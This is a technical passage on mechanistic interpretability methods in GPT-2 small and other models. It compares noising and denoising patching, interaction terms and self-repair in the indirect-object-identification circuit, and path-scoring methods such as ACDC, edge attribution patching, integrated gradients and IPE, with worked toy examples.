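\text{noising effect} &= \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h'),\\
\text{denoising effect} &= \Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r',h').
\end{aligned}
$$

Both replace $h'$ with $h$, but the rest of the model sees the IOI sentence in the first line and the pABC sentence in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between the head and its bypass:

$$\text{INT} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h') - \Phi(r',h) + \Phi(r',h').$$

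So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. This is the mediated interaction from VanderWeele's decomposition, with the head as mediator.

On 1,000 prompt pairs, head 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, and a noising effect of only 0.294. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, −2.281. These averages and the total effect of 3.68 determine the logit differences of all four runs relative to the pABC run, shown in the table.

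| | Rest of the model sees pABC | Rest of the model sees IOI |
|---|---|---|
| **9.9 has its pABC output** | 0 | 3.39 |
| **9.9 has its IOI output** | 2.58 | 3.68 |

Head 9.9 alone produces 70% of the total effect, and the rest of the model produces 92%. Either would look nearly sufficient if tested separately.

Self-repair explains the small noising effect, but it doesn't fully explain why the denoising effect is so large. One possible reason is that "Mary" doesn't occur in the pABC sentence. A negative head suppresses a name by attending to an earlier occurrence of it, so when 9.9 promotes "Mary" in the pABC run, 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to. If so, denoising with pABC sentences measures 9.9's effect without suppression from 10.7, the head that most counteracts it.

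### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' curvature formula, applied earlier to the network with four paths, follows from these four runs. Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ be the change in the head's output, $\delta_B = r - r'$ the change in its bypass, and $\Psi(z)$ the logit difference as a function of the residual stream $z$ to which the head writes. If $z'$ is the stream in the pABC run, the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. We can describe any point in it by how far each change has gone:

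$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B), \qquad 0 \le s,t \le 1.$$

The noising effect is the change in $g$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 with $t = 1$, and the denoising effect is the same change with $t = 0$. Writing each as an integral of the slope and subtracting gives

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\big[\partial_s g(s,1) - \partial_s g(s,0)\big]\,ds = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \partial_t\partial_s g\;dt\,ds = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

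where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

The maximum is over the parallelogram, and the last factor is the largest curvature in any direction. The interaction is zero if the head or its bypass doesn't change, or if $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) between the four runs. It is also zero if $\Psi$ is nonlinear but the effects of the two changes add. GPT-2's softmax, layer norm and activation functions are smooth, so the formula applies to the whole model.

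The bound suggests reducing interaction by choosing a counterfactual that changes the activations less. The interactions almost disappeared with a counterfactual that only swaps the names. The rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.919, compared with 0.509 for pABC sentences. In GPT-2 medium the correlation was only 0.15, so the two directions gave nearly unrelated rankings of the heads.

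Swapping the names gives closer agreement, but it also hides the heads that detect the repetition. None of the four Induction Heads then ranks in the top 26 for noising. A small interaction can therefore mean that the experiment no longer tests part of the mechanism.

### Is the denoising effect purer?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" and describe the noising effect as that effect plus an interaction. They show that denoising gives a path-specific effect in which the edges around the head keep their pABC values. Noising also gives a path-specific effect if we take the IOI sentence as the baseline, although their description makes it seem contaminated.

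Let $g$ contain every edge except those around the head. Starting from the IOI sentence, we hold the bypass at $r$ and switch the head's output from $h$ to $h'$. The path-specific effect of this change is

$$SE_g(\text{IOI} \to \text{pABC}) = \Phi(r,h') - \Phi(r,h) = -\,\text{noising effect}.$$

The denoising effect is $SE_g(\text{pABC} \to \text{IOI})$. Apart from the sign, the two scores measure the same kind of effect for opposite changes of input, as the two versions of Pearl's Theorem 3 measure one effect in reverse.

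The interaction is symmetric between noising and denoising, because exchanging the two sentences in the formula for INT only reorders its four terms and leaves the value the same. We could equally write the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction and call noising pure. Which effect looks simpler depends on the baseline, and we should choose the baseline to suit the question. To measure how much the model relies on head 9.9 when it reads an IOI sentence, we need the IOI sentence as the baseline.

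Uses of "natural indirect effect" conflict because the effect depends on the choice of reference. Pearl's formula gives the denoising effect when pABC is the reference, and the negative of the noising effect when IOI is the reference.

### Two rankings with different gaps

The table gives both scores for ten heads of the circuit, with their ranks among all 144. A positive score means the head's IOI output favours the correct name.

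| Head | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (Name Mover) | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 (Name Mover) | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 (Name Mover) | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 (Backup) | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 (S-Inhibition) | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 (Induction) | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
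| 3.0 (Duplicate Token) | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 (Previous Token) | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | +0.451 |
| 11.10 (Negative) | −0.849 | 143 | −0.828 | 143 | +0.021 |
| 10.7 (Negative) | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |

Noising greatly underestimates the Name Movers' contributions. Head 9.6 gets a negative score because the logit difference rises by 0.47 when the head's output is replaced. Someone who relied on noising would class it with the Negative Name Movers, although its direct effect favours the correct name. Changes in the rest of the model more than make up for the head's lost contribution.

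Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring the output of one of them, head 5.5, in a pABC run has almost no effect because the later heads that depend on it still have pABC inputs. These heads only work together, like the two components of the Nobel Prize circuit, so their interactions are positive.

However, the sign of the interaction doesn't identify the mechanism. It is also positive for head 10.7, which lowers performance less when the rest of the model runs on the IOI sentence. Each head's single score combines its interactions with every other component, so separating them requires patching heads together.

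### Which heads back up the Name Movers

For two heads or groups $A$ and $B$, the cross-interaction is the amount by which the noising effect of $A$ changes once $B$ has also been noised. With $Y(S)$ for the logit difference after noising the set $S$, it is

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A \cup B) - Y(\varnothing).$$

A positive cross-interaction means that each group matters more when the other is gone, as we would expect of a backup. The table lists the cross-interactions for the eight backup heads and head 10.7. For the backup heads, the second column of effects is the first plus the cross-interaction. The figures for 10.7 come from its two reported effects. The last column gives Ahmad and colleagues' slopes, where a negative slope means the same as a positive cross-interaction.

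| Head | Noising effect, Name Movers intact | Noising effect, Name Movers noised | Cross-interaction | Slope $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 | – |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 | −0.004 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 | −0.012 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 | – |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
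| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.7 (Negative) | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 | −0.886 |

The first four heads are the ones that resemble Name Movers, and three of them hardly interact with the Name Movers. The architecture explains part of this for 9.0, which is in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so removing those heads can't change its output. The same is true of 9.7. Both 9.0 and 9.7 may still contribute to the answer after the knockout.

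The largest changes come from heads 10.7 and 11.2, which hurt the model when the Name Movers are working and help it when they aren't. The cross-interaction of 10.7 alone exceeds the eight backup heads' total of 1.06. We can't read these numbers as shares of the repair, because the compensating heads also interact with one another. But both studies found the strongest responses in 10.7, 11.2 and 10.2, even though they used different counterfactuals and sets of Name Movers. Much of the repair that seemed to come from spare heads taking over therefore comes from heads that were already hurting the model and now hurt it less or help it.

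Gong and colleagues also use the change in a head's effect to search for backup heads, ranking heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the Name Movers are removed. For three removed heads, this change is the sum of seven interactions between the candidate and the removed heads (three pairwise, three involving two removed heads and one involving all three), and the method obtains it without measuring each interaction. The ranking placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads with similar effects on the output, the figure was about 40%. On other mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

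### Interaction across the whole circuit

Cross-interactions also show how the circuit depends on the heads outside it. Noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added up, noising all 144 would lower it by 6.19. Noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone, and the effect was also smaller in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

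The cross-interaction is therefore about −2.5. When the circuit is intact, the heads outside it raise the logit difference. Once the circuit has pABC activations, they push towards the wrong name, so noising them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1. The contribution of the outside heads depends on the circuit, so we can't treat the 1.44 as the part of the behaviour that the circuit doesn't explain.

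Within the circuit, the signs of the cross-interactions match the order in which heads pass on information. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and an earlier Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head have negative cross-interactions, because when one head in a chain is noised, the others contribute less. The eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover have positive cross-interactions. For example, noising head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

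MLPs can also compensate for one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing a year that must be later than one already given. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.216, which is the cross-interaction. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLPs as mostly a chain, but a chain would give a negative cross-interaction, so these two layers must also do overlapping work.

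### What freezing the other heads removes

Freezing the later heads removes every interaction that depends on their response. For example, head 10.7 can't offset the loss of 9.9 by changing its output. The direct effect still depends on the baseline, because the change in the patched head's output passes through MLPs and the final layer norm, whose responses depend on the rest of the residual stream.

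No attention layer follows layer 11, so its heads show roughly how large this remainder is. Their interactions with the bypass are +0.002 for 11.2, +0.015 for 11.9 and +0.021 for 11.10. The interaction is +0.365 for 10.7, which has one layer of heads after it, and −2.281 for 9.9, which has two. This suggests that most of the interaction passes through later heads, but doesn't prove it, because a head in layer 9 also has two more MLPs after it than a head in layer 11, and the size of the activation change differs between heads.

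Freezing the MLPs and the layer-norm scale as well makes the remaining map linear, but noising and denoising can still give different results. Noising freezes the scale at its value for the IOI sentence, and denoising freezes it at its value for the pABC sentence, so the same change in the head's output is divided by two different numbers. The results agree exactly only if the experimenter uses the same scale for both.

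Freezing later heads doesn't remove interactions before the sender, so the change in head 9.9's output still combines the effects of changes to its query, keys and values. Self-repair also returns when the receiver is a component before the logits. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries, they recomputed everything after the receivers. Head 10.7 could then respond to the weaker Name Movers, so the measured drop probably understates how much those queries matter.

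Vaidyanathan and colleagues' scores are for whole heads and groups of heads, and let the rest of the model change in response, so they don't measure the interaction for a single sender and receiver. The closest measurement discussed so far is Kadu and colleagues' test of one IOI connection, which found little interaction between its two ends but didn't compare the connection with its whole bypass. That comparison would take the same four runs as for a head. The change would be sent only from the sender to the receiver, once with everything else at its IOI values and once with everything else at its pABC values.

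## Later methods that hold different edges fixed

Wang and colleagues' algorithm passes a change from sender to receiver while freezing all other attention heads and recomputing the MLPs. Some later methods also recompute the heads in between, some test a single edge or a single complete path, and some replace patching with gradients. Most of them assign a number to a connection between two components, but the paths included in that number differ between methods.

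### One graph with eight paths

Consider a network with three components in successive layers. Each component reads the sum of everything before it and adds its own output:

$$A = x,\qquad B = 2(x + A),\qquad C = 3(x + A + B),\qquad Y = x + A + B + C.$$

The input can go through or around each component, so there are eight paths. "AC" will mean the path from the input through A and C to the output, skipping B. If the input switches from 0 to 1, the paths have these effects:

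| Path | Direct | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The network is linear, so each experiment's score is the sum of the paths it switches.

| Experiment | Paths scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A and recompute everything | A, AB, AC, ABC | 12 |
| Patch A with B and C frozen | A | 1 |
| Send A's change to C with B frozen | AC | 3 |
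| Send A's change to C with B free | AC, ABC | 9 |
| Patch A and C together, subtract the effect of patching A | C, BC | 9 |
| Patch the edge from B to C | BC, ABC | 12 |
| Change only what passes along one path | ABC | 6 |

Two of these experiments concern the relation between A and C and give a score of 9, but they have no path in common.

### Letting the heads in between respond

"Total-effect path patching", the method of *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, freezes nothing between sender and receiver. It runs the clean prompt with the sender's activation taken from the corrupted prompt, saves the activation that the receiver then has, and patches only that activation into a second clean run. If $\Delta$ is the logit difference between the tokens that the two prompts call for, the score for one pair of prompts is

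$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

the share of the total effect that passes from the sender through the receiver. In the graph above, the score from A to C is 9/24, or 37.5%. With B frozen it would be 3/24, or 12.5%.

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen3. Each prompt gives worked examples followed by a list of facts and rules, and the model writes out its deductions step by step. For instance, given the facts A, K and F, it might select A, apply rule 4 and derive D. The models' predictions were least certain at three kinds of token, which select a fact, determine whether another is added, or select a rule. For each kind, the researchers changed a fact or a rule in the prompt so that a different token became correct.

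A small group of heads handles each decision. Restoring the top 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads at the position just before the decision, or the same proportion in the other models, recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and about 60–85% for deciding when to stop adding facts. The heads that read the facts and rules are in earlier layers, and most groups of them had weaker effects, possibly because several heads carry the same information. When the researchers zeroed the top heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, the models got almost none of the reasoning steps right on the synthetic problems. Zeroing the same number of random heads did far less damage.

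These experiments support the choice of heads, but the connections between heads depend on the total-effect score. One of the strongest connections in Llama runs from head 2 in layer 10 to head 23 in layer 14, and the researchers interpret it as passing on a rule's conditions. The two heads are separated by the MLP in layer 10 and three full layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP. This allows 2 × 66³, or about 575,000, routes between them, without distinguishing token positions or separating queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues' algorithm would include only the 16 routes that pass through no other head.

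A high score therefore does not show direct communication, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also note that the receiver's own influence on the output limits the score, which favours pairs with strong receivers. If a receiver accounts for 30% of the total effect and a fifth of its change comes from the sender, the pair scores 6%. A pair whose receiver accounts for 2% can't score more than 2%, even if the receiver depends entirely on the sender. Dividing the score by the receiver's own effect would correct for this. In the graph, C has an effect of 18, half of which depends on A.

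*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves out the receiver's effect on the classification. It studies a model that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, and defines a path effect as the distance that the receiver's output moves when the sender is patched. One head in the first layer moved its four receivers by 1.19 to 1.45, and another moved the same four by 0.85 to 0.90. The two heads' confidence intervals over 2,000 jets are clearly separate. But a receiver's output can move far in a direction that no later component uses, so these distances don't show how much any connection affects the classification.

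### Removing heads before the search

The deductive-reasoning study saved computation by testing only pairs of heads that had already scored well individually. *APP* (Accelerated Path Patching; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) also selects heads before path patching, but it uses a pruning rule that requires little computation. One version of the rule scores a head by its weights and activations. The other uses the difference between the head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts, which favours heads that respond to the task. The method then applies path patching only to heads that at least one version keeps.

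On average, this removed 56% of the heads from the search. Across four models and five tasks, it reduced the computation by between 59.63% and 93.27%. The resulting circuits recovered 70.42% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76.00% for circuits from the full search.

A pruned head can't become a sender or a receiver, so the search never tests paths that lead through it to another candidate. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the full search found 21 heads that recovered 96.95% of the logit difference, and the accelerated search found 19 that recovered 82.47%. The two circuits shared 18 heads. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 large, the accelerated search found only 34% of the heads in the full search's circuit, but its 23 heads recovered more of the logit difference (79.65%) than the full search's 73 (73.94%). Missing some heads therefore doesn't always make a circuit worse,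 and the full search doesn't always find the smallest circuit.

### Patching two nodes together

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, compare the effect of patching two nodes with that of patching one. Let $E_u$ be the rise in the correct token's logit when node $u$ gets its clean value in a corrupted run, and $E_{u,v}$ the rise when $u$ and a later node $v$ both get theirs. The weight of the connection is the average of

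$$E_{u,v} - E_u.$$

They interpret a large positive weight as a sign that $v$ mediates part of $u$'s effect. The linear graph suggests a different interpretation. Patching A and C together has an effect of 21, and patching A alone has an effect of 12. The difference of 9 comes from C and BC, the two paths that reach C without passing through A. If C depended only on A, patching A would already restore C, so patching C as well would change nothing. The weight would then be zero even though C mediates part of A's effect.

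To find the effect along the paths that pass through both nodes, we add the single effects of A and C, which are 12 and 18, and subtract their joint effect. This gives $12 + 18 - 21 = 9$, the sum of the effects along AC and ABC, the same two paths that total-effect path patching scores. This value is the cross-interaction used for the backup heads with its sign reversed. In a nonlinear network, both differences also include interactions between the two patches and no longer correspond to a definite set of paths.

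Testing all pairs takes a lot of compute, because with 120 nodes, each a residual-stream state at one layer and token, every prompt has 7,140 ordered pairs. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore tested only selected pairs in GPT-2 small. In one experiment with ten prompt pairs, all ten candidate connections were statistically significant, and the strongest were at the last token in layers 9 to 11.

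A larger experiment tested pairs of nodes selected because their patching effects were correlated across prompts. These pairs scored 0.373 on a separate measure of how much one activation influences another, compared with 0.122 for random pairs. The results for mediation were more variable. These results support using correlations to find pairs worth testing, but they don't establish that the paired-patching weight measures mediation.

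### Pruning one edge at a time

The first widely used automatic search worked on edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, called their algorithm ACDC. It visits the components from the output back to the input. At each one, it takes the incoming edges in turn:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted input.
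2. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.
3. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC tests each edge in a model where some edges have reference values and others have counterfactual values, and this mixture changes as the search removes edges. An edge's score therefore covers only the paths through it that earlier removals haven't already switched to counterfactual values.

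We can see the consequences in the linear graph by measuring the change in the output and setting $\tau = 7$. At the output, the edge from C scores 18 and stays, while the edges from B, A and the input score 4, 1 and 1 and are cut. At C, the edge from B scores 12 and stays, while the other two score 3 each and are cut. In the intact network, the edge from A to B carries AB and ABC and would score 8, enough to stay. But AB has already been switched, so the edge scores only 6 and is cut. The edge from the input to B also scores 6 and is cut.

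B now receives nothing from the reference input, and the two remaining edges carry nothing from it. Each removal reduced the effect by less than 7, but together they reduced it by 24, the entire effect. The threshold limits the loss at each step but not the total, so researchers have to check the final circuit's performance.

The order in which ACDC takes the edges into one component also matters. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer that computes

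$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - p - q),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if $p$ or $q$ is 1. If both start at 1, setting the first to zero changes nothing, so ACDC cuts that edge. Setting the second to zero then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. With the opposite order, it would keep the other edge.

The order also mattered in a real model, the two-layer induction model, where Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they went through the heads in each layer in ascending rather than descending order.

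On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On IOI, ACDC missed the Negative Name Mover Heads when it used the logit difference, because cutting them doesn't hurt performance. When it used the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges, including edges between heads 10.7 and 11.10.

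### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs a new run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), instead estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

Let $e$ be what sender $u$ contributes to the input of receiver $v$ on the reference prompt, $e'$ its value on the counterfactual prompt, and $L$ the output measure. To first order, patching the edge changes $L$ by

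$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The receiver's input $v_{\text{in}}$ is a sum of contributions, so a small change in any one of them has the same effect as an equal change in the whole input. Hence $\partial L/\partial e = \partial L/\partial v_{\text{in}}$. The contribution is simply the sender's output $z_u$, so the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}.$$

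The forward passes give the change in every sender's output, and the backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver's input. Each edge then requires only a dot product of the two.

A sender affects the output only through its receivers, so the chain rule gives

$$\sum_v s(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top \sum_v \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}} = (z_u' - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u}.$$

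The right-hand side is the attribution score of the whole sender. The edge scores sum to it because the method treats the rest of the network as linear. Real edge effects generally don't sum to the sender's real effect, because changes sent to different receivers can interact in a later component. The equality also requires signed scores, while Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute value.

To see the difference, let C square its input instead of tripling it, so that $C = (x + A + B)^2$. The table gives the effects of A's three outgoing edges for the same switch from 0 to 1. "Reverting" means starting from the fully switched run and setting one edge back to its value before the switch. The last row uses integrated gradients, explained below.

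| Method | A → B | A → C | A → output | Sum | A as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching from the reference run | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Reverting in the fully switched run | 22 | 11 | 1 | 34 | 30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| With integrated gradients | 14 | 6 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

The scores from both gradient methods add up, unlike those from the two patching methods. But EAP gives 3 for a component with a real effect of 12, because the square is flat at zero and the gradient at the reference input is therefore zero along every path through C. The KL divergence causes the same problem in every model. It is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and EAP can't use it as a metric.

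Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores matched the results of real patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) on a small model that completes Python documentation. They examined some of the edges with the largest errors. As they moved each edge towards its corrupted value, the measure rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the effect. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over three tasks. A method can therefore rank edges usefully even if it estimates their effects poorly, but the fact that its scores add up is no evidence about whether the effects add up in the model.

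*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses EAP because actual patching requires a separate run for each edge. It ranks edges by absolute score so that the circuit includes edges that harm performance.

### Averaging the gradient between the two inputs

Integrated gradients use the average gradient along the path from the reference input to the counterfactual input, instead of the gradient at the reference input alone. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a version that applies every patch partially, by a fraction $\alpha$, in each forward pass and averages the resulting gradients.

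In the graph with the square, the input to C is $6\alpha$ when the switch has gone a fraction $\alpha$ of the way. The slope of the square there is $12\alpha$, which averages 6 over the whole switch. The edge from A to C therefore scores 6, halfway between its effect of 1 from the reference run and 11 from the fully switched run. The other entries in the last row of the table are also halfway between the two effects. Integrated gradients average over states in which the whole input is partly switched, so each edge gets a share of the interactions. Patching from the reference run measures a different quantity, so integrated gradients don't approximate it more closely here.

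This may help explain a result in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Its method, EAP-IG, produced highly faithful circuits with only five steps between the inputs, although its scores did not closely match those from real patching. Part of the mismatch may be numerical error, because five steps are fewer than the usual 20 to 300. With five steps, EAP-IG takes five times as much computation as EAP, and with one step the two methods are identical.

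In the general definition, the integral can follow any route between the two inputs, not only a straight line. *EAP-GP* (2025) starts from this definition and aims to reduce the errors caused by flat regions. The route can affect how the method divides an interaction between edges, as the order of switching did for whole paths.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by the directions that the gradients of many paraphrases share, without using a counterfactual input. The top ten components for IOI in GPT-2 small all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit. This method avoids the problem of choosing a counterfactual, but without a second input there is no change to send along a path, so the ranking doesn't estimate a path-specific effect.

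### Changing the messages along one path

An edge score usually covers many paths. In the linear graph, the edge from B to C scores 12, with 6 from the path BC and 6 from ABC. The score alone can't show how much of B's message originated in A. *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores complete paths from the input embedding to the logits.

For a path through $a$, $b$ and $c$, let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the inputs of these components in the reference run, and $x_a'$ the counterfactual input of $a$. The method calculates how the message changes at each step:

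$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_a &= f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a),\\
\Delta_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),\\
\Delta_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).
\end{aligned}
$$

It then adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and measures the change in the output. In the linear graph, the three changes are 1, 2 and 6. Component C receives the change in B but not the change in A directly, and neither of those changes reaches the output directly. Another version starts with $\Delta_a = -f_a(x_a)$, which removes the path instead of replacing it.

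This is the effect that Treeify gives when a single copy of the input switches. IPE adds a way to compute it that takes little compute, because only the components on the path have to run again. It also adds a search for the paths that matter.

The search starts at the logits and works backwards. It scores each component's connection to the output, drops the connections that score below a threshold, and extends the rest by one component at a time until they reach the embedding. When it scores an incomplete path, it gives the earliest component its full counterfactual output, so the score combines all the complete paths that end the same way. In the linear graph, the incomplete path from C to the output scores 18, the sum of the scores for the complete paths C, AC, BC and ABC.

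Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path contributes at most as much as the incomplete path it extends. This assumption fails when paths cancel. Suppose B reverses the sign of its input, so that $B = -(x + A)$, while C triples its input as before. Then $x + A + B$ is always zero, so C never changes. The search drops C at the first step, although the paths C and AC each have an effect of 3, and BC and ABC each have one of −3.

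A forward search could reuse earlier calculations, but the researchers rejected it because computing an exact score for an incomplete path from the input requires a full run of the model. They tried estimating the score with gradients, but this worked poorly in the early layers.

At a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the search found 97.5% of the heads and other nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit, but only 47.6% of its edges. The table compares the search with other methods on the MIB benchmark. CPR measures how well circuits of different sizes perform (higher is better), and CMD measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's (zero is best). The researchers also tested Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task.

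| Method | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR: Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD: Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
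| IPE, path replaced | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On GPT-2, replacing paths did about as well as patching edges directly. On Qwen-2.5, both versions of IPE performed much closer to random. The researchers suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model. The search would find more with a lower threshold, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

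The benchmark is also a poor test of path scores because it accepts only edge scores. Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths they had found through it. This counts shared paths repeatedly and discards the information that distinguishes their method.

### Path scores that add up

Single-path effects leave out interactions. In the graph with the square, the eight paths have effects of 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 4 and 4, in the order of the first table. They sum to 16, while the total effect is 42.

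Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, apply integrated gradients to whole paths. At each point between the two inputs, they multiply the slopes along the path by the rate at which the input is changing:

$$C_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_n}\cdots\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

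Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the components on the path, and each derivative covers only the direct connection between neighbours. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output. In the graph with the square, the contributions are 1, 1, 2, 6, 2, 6, 12 and 12, which sum to 42 and match the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues also found that path contributions matched Shapley values in their own toy network, and showed that path contributions equal path-patching effects in linear networks.

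EAP-IG doesn't guarantee such a sum, because it multiplies the average slope by the sender's total change. If the sender changes quickly where the slope is low and slowly where it is high, this product differs from the result of multiplying the slope by the sender's rate of change at each point and then averaging.

Liu and colleagues also search for the strongest paths differently from IPE. For every incomplete path, they calculate an upper limit on the strength of any path that extends it, and they always extend the one with the highest limit. When a complete path has the highest limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger, so cancellation can't hide one. On a laptop, the search handled a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons and about 10²⁸ paths. They tested it on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so we don't know how well it would work on a transformer. Points between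 two prompts' embeddings also don't correspond to actual text, which makes the averages harder to interpret for language.

### Separating the interaction inside an MLP

IPE runs each MLP as a whole, so a path's effect depends on what else enters the MLP. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to remove this dependence. If $p$ is the attention output and $q$ the incoming stream, they write the MLP as

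$$m(p + q) = m(p) + m(q) + \kappa(p, q),$$

where $\kappa$ is a "compensation" term that makes the equation exact. They split GPT-2 small's layers in this way, with separate terms for the 12 heads, so that each layer becomes a sum of 29 parts. Removing a path through one part then leaves all the others unchanged.

The compensation term $\kappa$ is the interaction between $p$ and $q$. If $m$ squares its input $p + q$, with $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the output is 9, the sum of $m(p) = 1$, $m(q) = 4$ and $\kappa = 2pq = 4$. Setting $p$ to zero in the real MLP lowers the output to 4, while removing only $m(p)$ lowers it to 8. Removing $m(p)$ has the same effect whatever the value of $q$, but the real MLP wouldn't output 8 with or without $p$. The skill paths contain no compensation terms, so they leave out these interactions.

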